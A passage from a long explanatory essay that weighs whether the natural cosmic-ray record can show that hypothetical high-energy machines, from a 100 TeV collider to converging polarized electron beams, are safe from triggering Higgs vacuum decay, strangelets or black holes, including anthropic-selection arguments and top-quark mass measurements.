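where n_s is the density of cosmic rays near their source. The volume of the box falls as E^-3 and the density as E^-2, which gives the fifth power. E₀ measures how crowded the source is. Even for the most extreme case, magnetars that accelerate cosmic rays mainly in their first ten seconds, it is only about 10 GeV.

At 10^10 GeV, each additional particle therefore divides the count by 10^45. The sixth-power rule gives about 10^10 hard collisions between two cosmic rays at this energy in open space, and the largest source enhancement factor, 10^59, raises that to 10^69. The rest follows:

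| Cosmic rays meeting at once | Expected number of meetings near 10^10 GeV |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10^69 |
| 3 | 10^24 |
| 4 | 10^-21 |
| 1,000 | 10^-44,800 |

On these figures, groups of three cosmic rays have met very often, but groups of four never have. Even with a tenfold increase in E₀, the expected number of four-ray meetings would be only 10^-11.

Even three-particle meetings are doubtful, because the figures assume that cosmic rays never leave the magnetars. If each ray leaves after 30 microseconds, the expected number of these meetings drops below 10^-25. Strumia also finds far fewer than one such meeting if the sources are wide regions around active galaxies.

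Heavy nuclei don't bring their particles close enough together. A lead nucleus delivers about 208 nucleons at once, but they are spread over about 10^-14 metres, which is tens of billions of times the width of a critical bubble.

### Why heat is a poor substitute

The early universe may have packed particles tightly enough. At a temperature of 10^10 GeV, a region the size of the critical bubble would have held about 100,000 of them. Some respondents to the survey by Stone and colleagues argued that if anything could trigger vacuum decay, the hot, dense early universe would already have done so.

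But particles in a hot plasma move at random, and they also hold the Higgs field back. Most of them get their mass from the field, so pushing it to a higher value makes them heavier, which costs energy. The effect is the same as giving the Higgs field an extra mass of about 0.35 times the temperature. Shakva (2025), in *Did our Universe Tunnel out of the Wrong Higgs Vacuum?*, writes the added energy as

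ΔV ≈ 0.06 h² T² e^(−h/2πT),

where h is the value of the field and T the temperature. When T equals the instability scale, this adds about 400 times the barrier's height in cold space.

Heat also makes the field fluctuate, which works in the other direction. *A Review of the Instability of Hot Electroweak Theory* explains how the two effects compete. Thermal fluctuations cross a barrier of energy E_c at a rate of roughly e^(−E_c/T). If E_c were fixed, no unstable vacuum could have survived a time when T was higher than E_c. However, the extra mass makes E_c grow in proportion to T, so the exponent never becomes small. The formula Strumia uses for it is

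S ≈ 6.0 π κ / |λ|, with κ ≈ 0.35.

For |λ| = 0.01, a typical value at high fields, this is about 660. The exponent for cold space at the same λ is four times as large, so decay is more likely in a hot plasma than in cold space. But even if each of the 10^89 particles in the region we can now see had provided one opportunity for decay, the expected number of decays would be only about e^-455.

Physicists have used our survival of this period to limit how hot the universe got and how heavy the top quark can be. *Higgs mass implications on the stability of the electroweak vacuum* (2011) derives a maximum for the reheating temperature, which the universe reached after its initial burst of expansion. *On the fate of the Standard Model at finite temperature* (2015) finds that a top quark heavier than about 173.6 GeV is ruled out if the temperature reached 10^18 GeV. The limit on the top quark is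 weaker if the universe was cooler, and nobody knows how hot the universe got. Both results concern random thermal fluctuations, so they reveal little about a thousand particles that arrive at the same moment.

Shakva suggests that the universe may have started in the deeper vacuum. If the field was equally likely to start at any value up to the Planck energy, the chance of starting in our vacuum was only about 10^-8. Reheating could then have driven the field from the deeper vacuum into ours. In the paper's model, the deeper minimum disappears once the temperature reaches a little under a quarter of the field's value at that minimum. This history is speculative, and the calculation assumes that the plasma was in thermal equilibrium, which it may not have been. If this history is right, the deeper vacuum could not exist during the hottest period, so the universe's survival of that period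 is no evidence about what a machine could do in cold space.

A collider that aimed many ordinary beams at one point would produce the same effect. Strumia expects the collisions to produce every known kind of particle and create something like a hot plasma, which would stabilize the Higgs field at the point where the builder wanted to destabilize it.

Heat might not protect other kinds of false vacuum. Pavešić and colleagues simulated a grid of quantum magnets in which a collision between two ripples started a decay. They suggest that the collision may have heated the grid locally and so helped it over the barrier.

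### Density without fast particles

Ordinary matter resists a higher Higgs field for the same reason hot plasma does. The online essay *Destroying the universe* uses this to rule out setting off the decay with a lump of very dense matter. Such a lump would also be hard to make, because the critical bubble holds 500 joules within a radius of 2.6×10^-25 metres, a density about 10^41 times that of a neutron star's core.

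Dense matter could have the opposite effect on an undiscovered field. *Density Induced Vacuum Instability* (Balkin, Serra and colleagues, 2021) studies fields whose barrier gets lower as the density of the surrounding matter rises. Above a critical density the barrier disappears, and the field rolls to its lower state without tunnelling. A small reduction in the barrier is enough for this if the minimum is shallow, but the barrier must almost vanish if the minimum is deep. The dense region must also be wide enough for the field to change from one value to the other inside it.

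The new state may stay trapped in the star or escape and spread through space. If it escaped, the energy of empty space would have changed after the first dense stars formed. Balkin and colleagues use the absence of any sign of this change to exclude some versions of these fields, but only those that real stars are dense and large enough to test. A device that held matter above neutron-star density over a wide enough region would therefore go beyond the natural record, even without accelerating particles.

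### A converging wave of Higgs bosons

A builder could try using only Higgs bosons to avoid the stabilizing effect of other particles. Strumia simulated a thin spherical shell of them as a classical wave moving inwards. The wave gets stronger in proportion to 1/r as the shell's radius r shrinks.

The first simulations used about 1,000 bosons with energies of around 10^10 GeV each, about 1,600 joules in total. Just below the threshold, the field at the centre rose far above the instability scale, but the bubble then dissolved and the wave travelled outwards again. With a slightly stronger wave, the bubble kept growing. In another run, about 2,600 bosons with a total energy of only 800 joules formed a larger bubble, and the decay began when the field was barely over the top of the barrier.

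In principle, each boson could have much less energy, but the number required grows roughly as the cube of the ratio of the instability scale to the energy per boson. At 1 TeV each, which is less than the energy of one LHC proton, it would take around 10^21 bosons with a total energy of 1.6×10^14 joules. The Sun emits that much in less than a trillionth of a second. But a 1 TeV Higgs boson travels only about 4×10^-13 metres before it decays, and nobody knows how to make so many within that distance of one point.

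Higgs bosons last longer when they move faster, and at 10^9 GeV they travel 0.37 micrometres on average before decaying. Strumia considers making them with many muon colliders arranged around the centre. In each collider, a muon and an antimuon of about 10^9 GeV would cross at an angle of roughly a ten-millionth of a radian, so that their centre-of-mass energy equals the mass of a Higgs boson. The boson they produce would carry their momentum towards the centre, while most other products would miss it.

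Even with beams focused to the quantum limit, only about one encounter between particles in 100 million would produce a Higgs boson. Producing a thousand bosons would therefore require about 10^11 encounters, all at the same instant. Photons could avoid this limit because they can share a state, but the scheme would need photons of 10^9 GeV, and existing lasers produce them at around one electronvolt.

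*Destroying the universe* raises a more serious objection. In the wave that Strumia simulated, each boson is spread over the whole shell and moves inwards from every part of it. But a collision between two muons makes a boson in one place, heading in one direction. To produce the right wave, each muon pair would have to be spread over the shell, with the two particles' positions and phases precisely linked. The essay gives an advanced civilization a 10% chance of producing the necessary state of the Higgs field, assuming that our vacuum is metastable. This is a personal judgement based on the 2023 version of Strumia's paper, which did not include a scheme that starts with electrons.

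### Beams of polarized electrons

Strumia added the electron scheme in a 2026 update, with help from the AI models Claude and ChatGPT. Four or more steady beams of electrons meet at a point and pass through it. The electrons are right-handed, meaning their spins point along their motion. They carry hypercharge, a relative of electric charge that the Higgs field also responds to, and they have few other interactions that would create unwanted particles.

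When packed densely enough, these electrons produce a very strong field that attracts Higgs particles and repels their antiparticles, so it can create pairs of them from empty space. The antiparticles escape, and the particles stay trapped around the centre, all in the same state. As in a laser, each trapped particle makes the creation of the next more likely, so their number grows exponentially. The Higgs field starts from the fluctuations of empty space and has to grow by a factor of only about e⁴ to contain the about 1,500 quanta that the decay requires.

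Electrons can't share a state, which limits how fast they can pass through a small region. In units where ħ and the speed of light are 1, the maximum number per unit time is about

p³ r² / 2π,

where p is their momentum at the centre and r the radius of the core. This determines how much energy they need. Slower electrons could not pass through the core quickly enough to build up the field.

The simulations used a core of about 3×10^-25 metres and varied the strength of the source, which Strumia labels Z. At Z = 90, the Higgs field grew to about twice the instability scale and then pulsed without forming a bubble. At Z = 100, it pulsed for about 10^-30 seconds before a bubble formed and expanded at the speed of light. Z = 100 corresponds to 16,000 electrons in the time light takes to travel one core radius, and about 20 million in total.

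The real threshold could be well away from Z = 100. Strumia chose favourable values for the source, found that factors of order one decide the outcome, and says that only a full calculation can show whether the scheme works. The simulation treats the beams as perfectly spherical. With four beams, this causes an error of about a quarter, which is larger than the difference between Z = 90 and Z = 100. The simulation does include two effects that oppose the growth. Newly created particles partly screen the source, and trapped top quarks give the Higgs field some extra mass.

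The simulation leaves out heating, which seems the most doubtful of its simplifications. Strumia estimates that a few per cent of the electrons would scatter off others on the way through. At that rate, several hundred would scatter in the time light takes to travel one core radius, and their debris could help stabilize the field. A builder might compensate with a stronger source, but doubling Z in a core of the same size would raise the energy per electron to only about 8×10^10 GeV.

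For Z = 100, each electron needs about 5×10^10 GeV, or 50 EeV. Cosmic rays regularly arrive with that much energy, and the record is more than six times higher. Two of these electrons colliding head-on would have a √s of at most 10^11 GeV, which cosmic-ray protons have probably reached many times. The whole stream would carry about 1.6×10^8 joules, roughly the energy in five litres of petrol. Even an accelerator that wasted 99.9999% of its energy would use far less than the Sun emits in a microsecond.

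A safety test that considered only the energy of each particle or colliding pair would therefore pass this machine, even though the machine might destroy everything in its future light cone. The test would ignore the number of particles that meet at once, which is thousands in the machine but only two or possibly three among cosmic rays. For this reason, *Destroying the universe* calls engineered many-particle collisions "totally unconstrained" by the cosmic-ray evidence.

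The main obstacle is focusing the beams. Particle bunches in existing colliders are about a micrometre wide, some 10^18 times too wide. Quantum uncertainty would allow a core of 3×10^-25 metres, which is about 50 times the electrons' wavelength, but the electrons would have to be packed almost as tightly as possible. The beams would also have to stay aligned to within a millionth of the smallest movement LIGO can detect. Raising the beam energy would not help much, because the Oide limit on spot size barely depends on it.

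## What our survival so far proves about the next experiment

For machines that collide particles in pairs, a simple statistical rule turns the natural record into a limit on the risk.

### The limit from a clean record

Suppose that every collision of some kind has the same unknown chance p of starting a disaster. The chance that N of them all pass harmlessly is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN reaches 3. If p were above 3/N, a clean record would therefore turn up less than one time in twenty. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand: when an event never happens in N trials, its rate is below 3/N at 95% confidence. A programme of M collisions then carries a total risk of at most about

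3M/N.

This is the ratio n/N from the usual cosmic ray argument, multiplied by 3 for 95% confidence or by 6.9 for 99.9% confidence.

For the LHC's two main detectors, M is about 2×10^17. The Earth alone supplies an N of about 3×10^22, which gives a bound of 2×10^-5, or one in 50,000. That is weak reassurance when the possible loss is a planet. Ellis and colleagues reach a much larger N by adding the Sun, which has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, and then the stars in other galaxies, assuming 10^11 galaxies with 10^11 stars each. They estimate that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 10^31 LHC programmes. For vacuum decay, where the speed of the products makes no difference, this lowers the bound to about 3×10^-31.

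A star-powered proton collider at 10^11 GeV makes about 60 hard collisions a second, against some 10^4 in the natural record if cosmic rays are evenly spread. Once 3M/N is no longer small, the highest total risk compatible with the record is 1 − e^(−3M/N):

| Running time | Hard collisions | 3M/N | Highest risk compatible with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 60 | 0.018 | 2% |
| 10 seconds | 600 | 0.18 | 16% |
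| 1 minute | 3,600 | 1.1 | 66% |
| 3 minutes | 10,800 | 3.2 | 96% |
| 1 hour | 216,000 | 65 | practically 100% |

If crowding near the sources raised the number of natural collisions a billionfold, the upper bound on the risk after a whole year would still be only 0.06%. A bound near 100% means that our survival so far no longer helps us limit the risk, and it isn't evidence of danger.

### Disasters that leave no witnesses

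The rule of three works only if someone would have noticed a failure. Nobody could notice vacuum decay, because the bubble would arrive at almost the same time as any warning of it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that this makes our survival much weaker evidence than it looks, because observers can only find themselves in places that have not yet been destroyed. Even if vacuum decay sterilized the average region of space every 10,000 years, the few observers left would still see an unbroken past. Ellis and colleagues don't account for this when they infer from the universe's continued existence that cosmic rays don't make bubbles.

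The problem largely disappears for strange matter and black holes, because they would destroy one body at a time and leave others for us to observe. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that every planet from Mercury to Neptune has survived for 4.6 billion years. If a black hole had swallowed one, its gravity would still pull on the others. Astronomers have also seen planets pass in front of other stars, and have found many stars more than 10 billion years old, which would capture dangerous particles more readily than planets do. Even a chain reaction that spread from star to star would appear as growing dark spheres in the sky if it moved slower than light.

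The survival of nearby bodies is weak evidence of safety if their destruction would also have killed us, and for strange matter it probably would have. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, expected a runaway conversion to release several million electronvolts per nucleon, in an explosion like a supernova. At 5 million electronvolts per nucleon, the Moon would release about 3.5×10^37 joules. If most of the energy came out as heat and debris instead of neutrinos, the Earth would receive roughly ten times the energy needed to blow it apart, and even Neptune's conversion would deliver enough to boil the oceans several times over. The Moon's survival, which the RHIC reviewers used as evidence, therefore has the same selection problem as our own. Distant stars avoid this problem because they can explode without harming anyone here, and Jaffe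 and colleagues note that supernovae occur only a few times per millennium in each galaxy.

### The date of the Earth's formation

To assess the risk of vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom look for evidence that could not be biased by our survival. They use Earth's formation date, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late for a habitable planet.

Suppose bubbles destroy regions of space at a constant rate of 1/τ. A region then survives to time t with probability e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, hardly any regions last long enough to form planets late, so nearly all observers should live on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom multiply an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date by e^(−t/τ), then calculate the probability that an observer's planet formed as late as ours. This probability is below 5% if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, below 1% if τ is less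 than 1.6 billion, and below 0.1% if τ is less than 1.1 billion. They conclude that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given place at most about once in a billion years.

The time that observers take to evolve cancels out of the calculation, as long as it doesn't depend on when their planet formed. The result assumes that we are typical observers, that the rate of catastrophes is constant and that the estimated history of planet formation is about right. Tegmark and Bostrom expect errors in that history to change the result by perhaps 20%, and regional variations in the density of matter to change the risk by about 10%.

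Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, found a more basic flaw. The factor e^(−t/τ) includes the time before the planet existed, so it makes sense only for a catastrophe that would also have stopped the planet from forming. A strangelet that passed through a gas cloud long before the Sun formed would probably be gone by the time Earth existed. If catastrophes can strike only finished planets, a planet that formed late has the same chance of lasting long enough for observers to evolve as one that formed early, so its formation date gives no information about the risk.

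Kent is right about most of the hazards on Tegmark and Bostrom's list, but the argument works for a vacuum bubble, the one hazard for which it is needed, because a bubble would prevent later planets from forming.

### Whether survival needs correcting at all

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is ordinary evidence. Someone who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from the fact that they reached 100. But if the ten were chosen at random in their youth and all reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. The strength of the evidence depends on how the sample was chosen, not only on whether every member survived.

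To show which case is more like ours, Thomas imagines a Martian who is safe from the Earth's supervolcanoes and studies their history. She can treat the planet's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same history differs from her only in knowing "I am the human", and that has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so the two should reach the same estimate.

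Thomas applies the same reasoning to vacuum decay. The existence of observers is itself evidence that bubbles are rare, but Tegmark and Bostrom take it for granted and consider only what the late date adds. Using all 13.7 billion years of survival, Thomas finds that τ is at least 4.5 billion years at the 95% level, instead of 2.5 billion.

The argument is persuasive, though Thomas admits that one premise is controversial: that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers exist. A safety case doesn't have to settle this. If the natural collisions were spread evenly over 13.7 billion years, both methods give limits on the chance per collision:

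| Confidence | Survival as ordinary evidence | Earth's formation date only |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.0/N | 5.5/N |
| 99% | 4.6/N | 8.6/N |
| 99.9% | 6.9/N | 12/N |

Tegmark and Bostrom's correction for observer selection weakens the bound by less than a factor of two. It would also lower the minimum exponent inferred earlier from the vacuum's survival, about 460, by less than 1. For a machine at 10^11 GeV, the uncertainty about crowding near cosmic-ray sources matters far more.

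### Bubbles that have not reached us

Even if we accept survival as ordinary evidence, we can count only the collisions in our past light cone. If a bubble started 500 million years ago in a galaxy a billion light years away, it would be about halfway here, and that galaxy would still look normal. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a bubble that starts today more than about 17 billion light years away will never arrive.

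The light cone narrows towards the present, so recent collisions make up very little of the record. Strumia calculates its volume for a universe without the recent acceleration. Splitting that volume up by date, and assuming that cosmic rays have always been as dense as they are now, gives:

- Half of the collisions in the record happened more than about 9 billion years ago.
- Only about 0.016% happened in the last billion years. Of the 10^4 hard collisions above 10^11 GeV, that is one or two.
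- For every collision in the record, about 200 more have happened in the part of the universe we can now see, but too far away or too recently for a bubble to have reached us.

The record therefore depends mostly on cosmic rays from a period that nobody has observed directly. Nine billion years ago, the microwave photons that slow the fastest protons were about twice as energetic and eight times as dense as today. Unless the sources were much more active then, N is smaller than the usual estimate.

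The correction is harmless for the LHC. If the number of stars had been constant, about one in twenty of the 10^31 natural programmes would lie inside our light cone, and the bound would rise from 3×10^-31 to 6×10^-30.

The light cone also makes the danger grow with time, because its volume has increased roughly as the fourth power of the universe's age. Tegmark and Bostrom credit Jordi Miralda-Escudé with pointing out that the chance of survival should then be e^(−(t/τ)^4) instead of e^(−t/τ). If survival counts as ordinary evidence, this raises the 95% limit on τ from 4.5 to about 10 billion years. But because most of the danger comes late, the present rate could be as high as 0.9 bubbles per billion years, compared with 0.22 for a constant rate.

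### Nature's rate and the machine's share

The claims "natural disasters of this kind are rare" and "the machine adds little risk" can each be true without the other, but people often infer the second from the first.

The LHC would add little to the danger of vacuum decay even if natural decays were common. Ellis and colleagues estimate that the universe repeats the LHC's whole programme about 3×10^13 times a second. Roughly a tenth of those repetitions enter our past light cone each second, or about 10^21 in ten years. The LHC therefore adds about one part in 10^21 to the existing danger. If bubbles struck the average region every 10,000 years, the natural risk over ten years would be one in 1,000, and the LHC would add about 10^-24. This comparison doesn't rely on our survival, so observer selection can't weaken it.

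At 10^11 GeV, however, the star-powered machine makes hard collisions far faster than nature does. Nature has added one to our light cone every 1.4 million years on average, while the machine makes as many in one second as nature made in about 80 million years. Natural vacuum decay could therefore be too rare to worry about even if the machine were deadly. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of one natural catastrophe per 1.1 billion years, at 99.9% confidence, would be compatible with a machine that triggered one every 13 seconds.

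Tegmark and Bostrom state that their result requires events like those in the experiment to happen more often in nature. For existing accelerators, they assume that nature triggers such disasters at least 1,000 times as often, which turns one catastrophe per billion years into an accelerator risk of at most 10^-12 a year. Kent replies that the factor falls from 1,000 to 10 under the most cautious assumptions Jaffe and colleagues considered. The objection is serious for strangelets, but it hardly matters for vacuum decay at RHIC, because natural collisions far outnumber those in the collider.

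Turchin (2022) warns in *A Pin and a Balloon* that if we have survived by luck, a catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action could set it off. This could apply to the climate, Turchin's subject, because a system under growing strain gets easier to tip over. It doesn't apply to cosmic-ray collisions. A vacuum that has survived 10^4 of them is no closer to decay than it was before the first, and the next collision is as likely to trigger decay as any other.

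The acceptable level of added risk depends partly on values. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent multiplies the bound of 2×10^-8 that Dar and colleagues derived for RHIC by the world's population and gets up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that, to match the standards governments apply to radiation, the risk of destroying the Earth should be no more than about 10^-15 a year, even if future generations are given no weight. To show on its own that the 10^11 GeV machine meets this standard, the natural record would have to contain about 6×10^24 hard collisions at that energy. That is 6×10^20 times the open-space estimate, and about 20 times what even the most crowded sources would supply if particles leave them as quickly as expected.

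## Judging five proposed machines against the natural record

The natural record can support a machine's safety against one hazard but not another, because the motion of a collision's products matters for black holes and strangelets but not for vacuum decay. The other four conditions (energy, the number of collisions, the kind of particle and the number of particles colliding at once) apply to every hazard.

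The least powerful of the five machines is the 100 TeV proton collider that CERN has proposed. A cosmic-ray proton needs 5.3 EeV to match its collision energy when hitting a proton at rest. At the Auger flux, about 6×10^18 particles of at least that energy have hit the Earth in its lifetime, and perhaps a tenth of them were protons. By Shiltsev's figures, the collider would make about 10^18 collisions a year at its two main crossing points, so it would exceed the Earth's lifetime total of such proton collisions within its first year. The Sun has 12,000 times the Earth's surface area and has taken enough hits for its survival to limit the risk from 20 years of running to about 1%, which is still a weak limit.

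Collisions between cosmic rays in space provide a much better limit. When two iron nuclei of 2.8 million GeV each collide head-on, the collision energy is 100 TeV per pair of nucleons. The formula that Jaffe and colleagues used for RHIC gives about 7×10^37 such collisions in our past light cone, which lowers the bound on vacuum decay to about 10^-18. The nuclei carry only a hundred-thousandth of the record cosmic-ray energy, so the dispute over the composition of the highest-energy cosmic rays doesn't affect the result.

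The collider fails the comparison with nature on the motion of its products, because the survival of white dwarfs doesn't rule out all the stable neutral black holes it could make if space has two extra dimensions. For those that remain possible, the case for safety depends on the theory that such holes evaporate.

A proton ring on the Earth's orbit would reach about 5×10^9 GeV, half the cautious estimate for natural head-on collisions. If a tenth of the cosmic rays are protons, about 10^10 hard collisions at that energy have happened in open space. At the luminosity proposed for the 100 TeV collider, the ring would make one hard collision every 600 years, so the natural record easily covers it. If a star powered the ring and every proton collided once per turn, the ring would make as many hard collisions as the whole natural record in about five days. If the cosmic rays were mostly heavy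 nuclei, the margin would be smaller but would not disappear. Iron nuclei would need 150 EeV each to match the ring's energy, which is close to the highest energy that Auger's data suggest for iron, but each pair of nuclei contains 56 × 56 pairs of nucleons, so the record would still include about a million hard collisions. The white-dwarf evidence has the same gap for the ring, and the ring has enough energy to reach all of that gap.

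The natural record can't establish the safety of colliding beams from two 100 AU linear accelerators, because their collision energy of 3×10^15 GeV is 30,000 times the higher estimate of the natural maximum. Even head-on collisions between cosmic rays crowded near their sources would match it only if the protons had 1.5×10^24 eV each, about 1,500 times the limit for known kinds of source. Using a star's entire power output, the machine would still produce only one hard collision every 15,000 years. If the exponent suppressing vacuum decay is 1,000 and 80% of it remains, each collision would have a chance of about e^-800 of starting the decay, but no natural collisions support that figure.

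The verdict on a star-powered collider at 10^11 GeV depends mainly on astronomy. In a million years, it would make 2×10^15 hard collisions. If a fraction f of the cosmic rays near 50 EeV are protons, the natural record contains about

N ≈ 10^4 × f² × F

collisions, where F is the source enhancement factor. If f and F are both 1, the collider passes on energy and fails on number after three minutes. Limiting its total risk to 1% would require f²F to be at least 6×10^13. Newborn magnetars could supply an F of 3×10^19 even if particles leave them quickly. The limit would then be 2×10^-8 if all the particles are protons, or 2% if one in a thousand is. If none are, the machine already fails on energy, because iron nuclei would need 2,800 EeV each. Radiation losses make it doubtful that magnetars can accelerate protons this far in so small a space, so a safety case shouldn't count on the larger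 values.

Converging beams of polarized electrons at 5×10^10 GeV per particle differ decisively from the natural record because thousands of particles meet at once, compared with two or possibly three in nature. The kind of particle is also a clear mismatch, because nobody has detected cosmic-ray electrons anywhere near these energies. The collisions between pairs are unremarkable in energy and number. Two electrons meet at no more than 10^11 GeV, and one firing would involve up to about a million scatterings between electrons, roughly the number of hard collisions that cosmic-ray protons have had at similar energies.

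| Machine | First failure | Verdict | If cosmic rays are heavy | If the source enhancement is large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TeV proton collider | Motion of the products | Covered for vacuum decay; stable neutral black holes need theory | No change for vacuum decay | No change |
| Proton ring on Earth's orbit | Motion of the products (number of collisions, if a star powers it) | Covered for vacuum decay at ordinary luminosity | Still covered, with a smaller margin | A star-powered ring could run for much longer |
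| Two 100 AU linear accelerators | Energy | Not covered for any hazard | No change | No change |
| Star-powered collider, 10^11 GeV, a million years | Number of collisions | Not covered after the first minutes | Fails on energy instead | Covered for vacuum decay if f²F is above about 6×10^13 |
| Converging electron beams | Kind of particle, then number meeting at once | Not covered, and theory suggests real danger | Also fails on energy | No change |

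### Measuring the Higgs potential

The converging beams can trigger decay of the Higgs vacuum only if the Higgs potential turns downward, which depends mostly on the mass of the top quark. Baer and Barger (2026), in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, give 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV as the highest mass that leaves the vacuum completely stable, assuming no new particles below the Planck energy. The average of the measurements suitable for comparison is 172.1 ± 0.6 GeV, less than one standard deviation above that limit. An analysis that accounts for toponium, a short-lived bound state of a top quark and its antiparticle, gives a mass 2.6 standard deviations above it. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) also places the measurements close to the limit and concludes that they still allow a stable vacuum.

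The most precise measurements of the top quark's mass come from adding up the energies of the particles it decays into and comparing the total with a simulation. This gives a slightly different kind of mass from the one the stability calculation needs. The two differ by 0.6 to 0.9 GeV, which is as large as the gap in question. Franceschini, Strumia and Wulzer (2022), in *The collider landscape*, doubt that the upgraded LHC can improve on this method enough.

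An electron–positron or muon collider could do better by measuring how often top pairs appear as the energy rises past twice the top quark's mass. The rate there is so sensitive to the mass that measuring the rate to within 10% would determine the mass to within about 0.09 GeV. A luminosity of 10^33 cm^-2 s^-1, a tenth of the LHC's design value, would be enough, and the machine could fit in the LHC's tunnel. Franceschini and colleagues estimate that establishing vacuum instability requires an error in the top mass of about 0.25 GeV. Determining the energy scale of the instability to within 20% requires an error of 0.05 GeV and a value for the strength of the strong nuclear force about nine times as precise as today's.

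In Franceschini and colleagues' formula, lowering the top quark's mass by 1 GeV raises the energy scale of the barrier twentyfold, so the converging electrons would need about 10^12 GeV each.

However, these measurements test only the Standard Model. Detering, Enguita and colleagues (2025) point out in *Higgs Criticality and the Metastability Bound* that new particles at around 1 TeV or below could destabilize the vacuum. Baer and Barger note that supersymmetry, which predicts a partner for every known particle, would remove this instability but could create other low points in the potential. Even an exact measurement of the top quark's mass would not rule out either possibility.

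Strumia mentions a more direct way to infer the shape of the potential, including the depth of the lower vacuum, using few-particle collisions at very high energy. These collisions should be safe, and they could reveal particles that the top-quark measurement misses. But they would have to reach roughly the instability scale, which is near the edge of the natural record, and a builder could call them safe only by trusting the theory they are meant to test. They could also miss a field that hardly interacts with the beam particles.

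### Raising energy and intensity in steps

Collider energies have risen in steps, from about half a GeV in the first machines in 1964 to 13,600 GeV at the LHC. A cautious civilization could keep raising the energy in steps and stop if anything unexpected happened.

Small steps provide very little protection against a disaster that gives no warning. After N harmless collisions, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 3M/N on the risk of the next M. To keep that bound below 1%, each step can add only a third of a per cent to the number of collisions so far, so doubling the total takes about 200 steps. Small steps don't reduce the overall risk either, because if the vacuum would decay on the ten-thousandth collision, it would do so whether the builder got there in one step or a hundred. A safe record at lower energies may also be little evidence of safety at higher ones if the danger has a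 sharp threshold, as it did in the simulated grid of quantum magnets.

Working up in steps is more useful when a result short of disaster would show that the theory is wrong. A 100 TeV collider could look for a process that changes the number of protons and neutrons and should be far too rare to appear. The converging beams might also produce a warning sign, because in Strumia's simulation a source just too weak to set off the decay still made the Higgs field pulse. A builder who started much lower could compare the pulses with the predicted ones and adjust the theory. But the margin between pulsing and decay is narrow, and the last safe firing might look much like the one before it.

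### Looking for other civilizations' accelerators

If another civilization has already run such a machine, its collisions could count towards the natural record. One star-powered collider running for a million years at 10^11 GeV would add 2×10^15 hard collisions, about 200 billion times as many as cosmic rays have had in open space.

Lacki argues that the best way to find such an accelerator is to look for neutrinos. The wasted collisions should produce huge numbers of them, and neutrinos cross the universe almost freely. A shield to stop them inside a Planck accelerator the size of a planetary system would need more than 10,000 times the Sun's mass.

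Earth-based detectors are too small for such rare particles, so astronomers have used the Moon as a detector. A neutrino that hits the lunar surface starts a shower of particles, which gives off a flash of radio waves. The NuMoon project watched for these flashes with a Dutch radio telescope for 47 hours and found none. Combining results from several experiments, Lacki concludes that neutrino sources with the power of a galaxy must be more than 100 megaparsecs apart on average, for neutrino energies between 10^18 and about 3×10^24 eV.

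At higher energies, Lacki sets an indirect limit using gamma rays. About one neutrino in 1,400 should hit a microwave photon on its way here, and roughly half the energy of those neutrinos ends up as gamma rays. The faintness of the gamma-ray sky implies that the neutrino sources are, on average, at least 30 megaparsecs apart.

These limits assume that the sources have shone steadily in all directions for about ten billion years and that their neutrinos escape. The limits are also averages, so they don't rule out sources within the nearest 30 or 100 megaparsecs. NuMoon could have missed a galaxy-powered source only 2 megaparsecs away, between two and three times as far as the Andromeda galaxy. A star-powered machine would be ten billion times fainter. At neutrino energies of 10^26 eV, detecting one even within 10,000 light years would take a detector as large as the Earth's surface, running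 for a year.

Failing to find another civilization's accelerator would not strengthen the safety argument. Our survival already suggests that nobody in our past light cone has triggered vacuum decay, but it doesn't show whether anyone has run collisions at these energies. Only finding a working accelerator would help, and astronomers would still have to determine its energy, its beams and how long it had been running.

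### Why distance does not protect against vacuum decay

Putting a dangerous machine around a remote star would protect distant bodies from strange matter or a stable black hole, which would destroy only the bodies near the machine. A vacuum bubble, however, would keep growing. Scientific American compares its wall to a detonation wave because the energy released behind the wall drives it outward, so it doesn't weaken with distance as the light from an explosion does. Only the expansion of space limits the bubble's reach, to around 17 billion light years.

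There would also be almost no warning. A signal that leaves along with the wall can get ahead only if the wall moves more slowly than light. For a wall that is slower by Δv, the warning at distance D is about

t ≈ D Δv / c².

Sengupta, Stojkovic and Dai (2025), in *The Signals of Doomsday I*, suggest that friction with matter could slow the bubble wall, and calculate what particles the wall would send ahead. In their example, the bubble starts a million light years away and its wall moves 1 km/s slower than light, which gives about three years' warning. For a machine 100 AU away, the same formula gives a sixth of a second. Three years' warning would be little use, because a ship would have to travel at more than 99.9997% of the speed of light to stay ahead of the wall.

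Strumia considers whether a builder could contain the bubble instead. Most particles become extremely heavy inside it, so an intense enough bath of particles around it would push back on its wall. If the lower vacuum is about as deep as the barrier is high, a bubble wider than about 10^-16 metres takes more energy to hold back than it has released. Light covers that distance in 3×10^-25 seconds. If the lower vacuum is as deep as the Planck scale allows, Strumia expects control to be impossible.

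### Theory or natural tests

A superintelligence might understand physics so well that it could do without natural tests. The argument against relying on a calculation alone comes from *Probing the Improbable*, by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for safety is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A safety calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. In the paper's example, a report puts a risk at one in a billion. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the total risk is just over one in a million. Retractions of scientific papers suggest that serious flaws are at least that common. The retraction rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal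 received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

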